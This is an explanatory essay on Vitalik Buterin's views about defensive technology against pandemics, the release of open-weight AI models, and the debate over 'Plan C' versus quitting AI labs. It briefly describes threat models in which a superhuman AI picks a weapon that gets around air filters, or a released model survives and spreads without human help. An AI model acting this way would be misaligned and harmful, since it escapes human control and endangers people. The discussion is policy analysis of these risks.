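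In January 2025, Buterin illustrated this with a story set in 2042. On prediction markets, the chance of a new disease reaching at least 10,000 cases is 60%. Most people do nothing special, because the buildings they use already have good filters and ventilation. People also carry a device that can detect the virus after 15 minutes in a room. About 60% of them wear masks when it sounds an alarm and stay home if they test positive. The outbreak is over two months later, although, based on models, it could have been five times as bad as Covid.

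Suppose, using invented numbers, that each infected person would normally infect six others and that the precautions prevent 60% of infections. Each person still infects 2.4 others, so the disease spreads. If filters have already cut the number from six to two, the same precautions reduce it to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. Stopping it doesn't require identifying the attacker or preventing the other 40% of infections.

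Filters are also hard to abuse, because cleaning a building's air doesn't let a government read people's messages or give anyone power over the building. The detectors in the story are easier to abuse, because a device that records which rooms a person has been in could be very useful to the police. Buterin proposed protecting the data with zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person. Those protections have to work against the government as well as hackers, or detectors built to protect people's health will also serve as a surveillance system.

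But air filters work better against some attackers than others. They might stop a terrorist group that manages to release one virus. A superhuman AI could study which buildings have filters and choose a weapon that spreads through food or water instead, so filters would remove only one of its options. Filters also do nothing about a dictator who never uses a disease.

Encryption and secure computers can protect a person from criminals, secret police and AI. Buterin's defences against human misuse and misaligned AI therefore overlap a good deal, but not completely. They overlap most for attacks that people could carry out today and least for an AI with its own army.

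### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights defends against one danger but can make another worse. It makes it hard for a company or government to cut people off from AI, but it also gives the model to attackers, and nobody can take the weights back.

By November 2026, Buterin had become openly sympathetic to open-weight labs in China and elsewhere, and found it hard to take seriously the accusation that they are "distillation attackers". Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and the leading American companies object when competitors do this with their models. According to EconoTimes, he thinks wider access can serve political as well as defensive purposes when the alternative is for whole countries to depend on a few firms.

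The political argument is strong for countries and medium-sized companies. A hospital system in Brazil that runs an open model on its own machines can keep using it after a trade dispute with the United States. The argument is weaker for individuals, who usually can't afford the hardware for the best open models and have to rent it.

The danger of a release depends largely on how long defenders need to prepare. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in hospital software. If its developer publishes it today, an attacker might use it tomorrow, but the hospitals need 60 days to repair their systems. The developer could give the hospitals access 60 days before publishing the model. Most of the danger would have passed by the time it was published, and the hospitals wouldn't depend on the developer forever.

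A delay of 60 days makes almost no difference if the model can help somebody design a pathogen, because fitting the world's buildings with air filters would take many years. Buterin's preference for openness is therefore much easier to defend in cybersecurity than in biology, at least until the filters are in place. A developer could publish a model with the biological knowledge removed, but would have to be sure that nobody could train it back in.

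Publishing a model's weights can either reduce or increase the risk from misalignment. Independent researchers can examine the model closely and may find faults that its developer missed or hid, but if a fault is serious, no one can switch off all the copies. The benefit to researchers probably matters more when the model is too weak to do much harm by itself. Publishing the weights of a model that might be able to survive and spread without human help would be reckless.

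### Plan C

By early 2026, Buterin worried that companies and governments were using "AI safety" to dominate others, according to MEXC. Anthropic had recently won praise for refusing to let the American government use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Buterin still objected to a leading company deciding what counts as safe, because the strongest would then write the rules.

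The dispute became sharper in the autumn. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), many AI executives and researchers thought by then that they were in a race none of them could safely slow down alone. Some employees decided to leave, including the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Scott Alexander called the view that they were obliged to leave "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). On this view, companies, employees and countries that understand the danger should stop building advanced AI and warn everybody else, even if their competitors continue.

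Alexander opposed SURA because he wanted to keep another option open, which he called Plan C. In Buterin's summary, it has four steps:

1. The companies that care about alignment race ahead and widen their lead over those that don't.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause.
3. They use the pause to make one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

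EconoTimes describes the second step as a push for a worldwide halt, but in Buterin's account only the safety-minded companies pause, and there may be only one of them. A worldwide halt would need other countries to agree, while under the plan he describes, nobody outside the companies has any say.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagrees with Alexander but sets out his argument. Alexander would prefer a global pause and still supports campaigning for one, but he thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, a large share of the futures in which humanity survives are ones where the leading companies take alignment seriously. A campaign that persuades all the careful people to leave those companies would therefore make things worse if the global pause failed. SURA makes sense only if alignment is so unlikely to succeed under Plan C that there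 is little to lose.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar argument about countries. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* as wanting to keep the lead of democracies "as large as possible" to give them room to slow down. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and no one had a clear answer. She thinks the fear of losing to China doesn't depend much on the measured gap, so a bigger lead may never make Americans feel safe enough to slow down.

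Racing also gains a careful company no extra time for safety work if its reckless rival speeds up by the same amount. Suppose the careful company would reach dangerous AI in 24 months and the reckless one in 30, which leaves six months for safety work. If the careful company races and gets there in 18 months while its rival still needs 30, it has twelve months. But if the rival speeds up too and arrives in 24, the careful company still has only six months, and dangerous AI exists half a year sooner.

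Rivals often speed up when the leader does, because they copy its methods, hire its staff and train on its models' answers. The obvious way to prevent this is to keep the best models inside the company and tell outsiders as little as possible. This secrecy works best when nobody else can check what the company is doing.

Buterin's main objection was moral, and he took it from Alexander's own earlier writing. Alexander had argued that honest debate is an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, while violence and rhetoric work equally well for anyone. Buterin thought racing ahead to gain power over everyone else was a symmetric weapon, because it works just as well for a company with bad motives, or for one that means well but is wrong about its AI. He compared Alexander's plan with a crude, nationalistic post by an American technology entrepreneur and concluded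 that the two were basically the same despite their very different tone.

That comparison is a little unfair, because a company that uses its lead for safety would do more good than one that uses it for domination. But outsiders can't easily tell which a company will do, and its own employees may not know until it has the lead. Buterin's principle is a good reason for the public not to trust anybody who proposes Plan C, but it is less helpful to an employee at a careful company already in front, who must decide whether leaving would slow the race or only change who wins. Mowshowitz thinks that quitting and raising the alarm obviously works, and that in any case people should not help build something that might kill everyone.

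In 2023 and 2024, Buterin feared that frightened people would hand control to one organisation. In his 2026 criticism, he described how power could also become concentrated among several well-meaning groups without anybody handing it to them. According to EconoTimes, he argued that once several companies following Plan C were racing each other, the pressure to stay ahead would reward secrecy, and each company would trust fewer and fewer outsiders. A small number of executives, advisers and officials would end up making the decisions about AI.

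That scenario requires neither misaligned AI nor misuse in the ordinary sense. Even if everyone involved sincerely wanted to protect humanity, the people left out would have no way to object and would depend on the winners' generosity. Buterin noted that the leading companies' plans for sharing the gains mostly concerned their own countries and included no enforceable arrangement for anyone else.

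He suggested that employees who think the work is too dangerous could instead follow SURA, move to projects that are entirely for the public good, or leave with dignity. He also proposed splitting a model's weights between countries, which he called a "transparent sandbox". This is a compromise between a closed model and an open one, since attackers couldn't download the model and its developer couldn't use it alone. It has a similar weakness to the soft pause, because if the model needs every part to run, any country that holds one can shut it down. The countries would also have to agree to the arrangement before one of them had a model it wanted to keep for itself.
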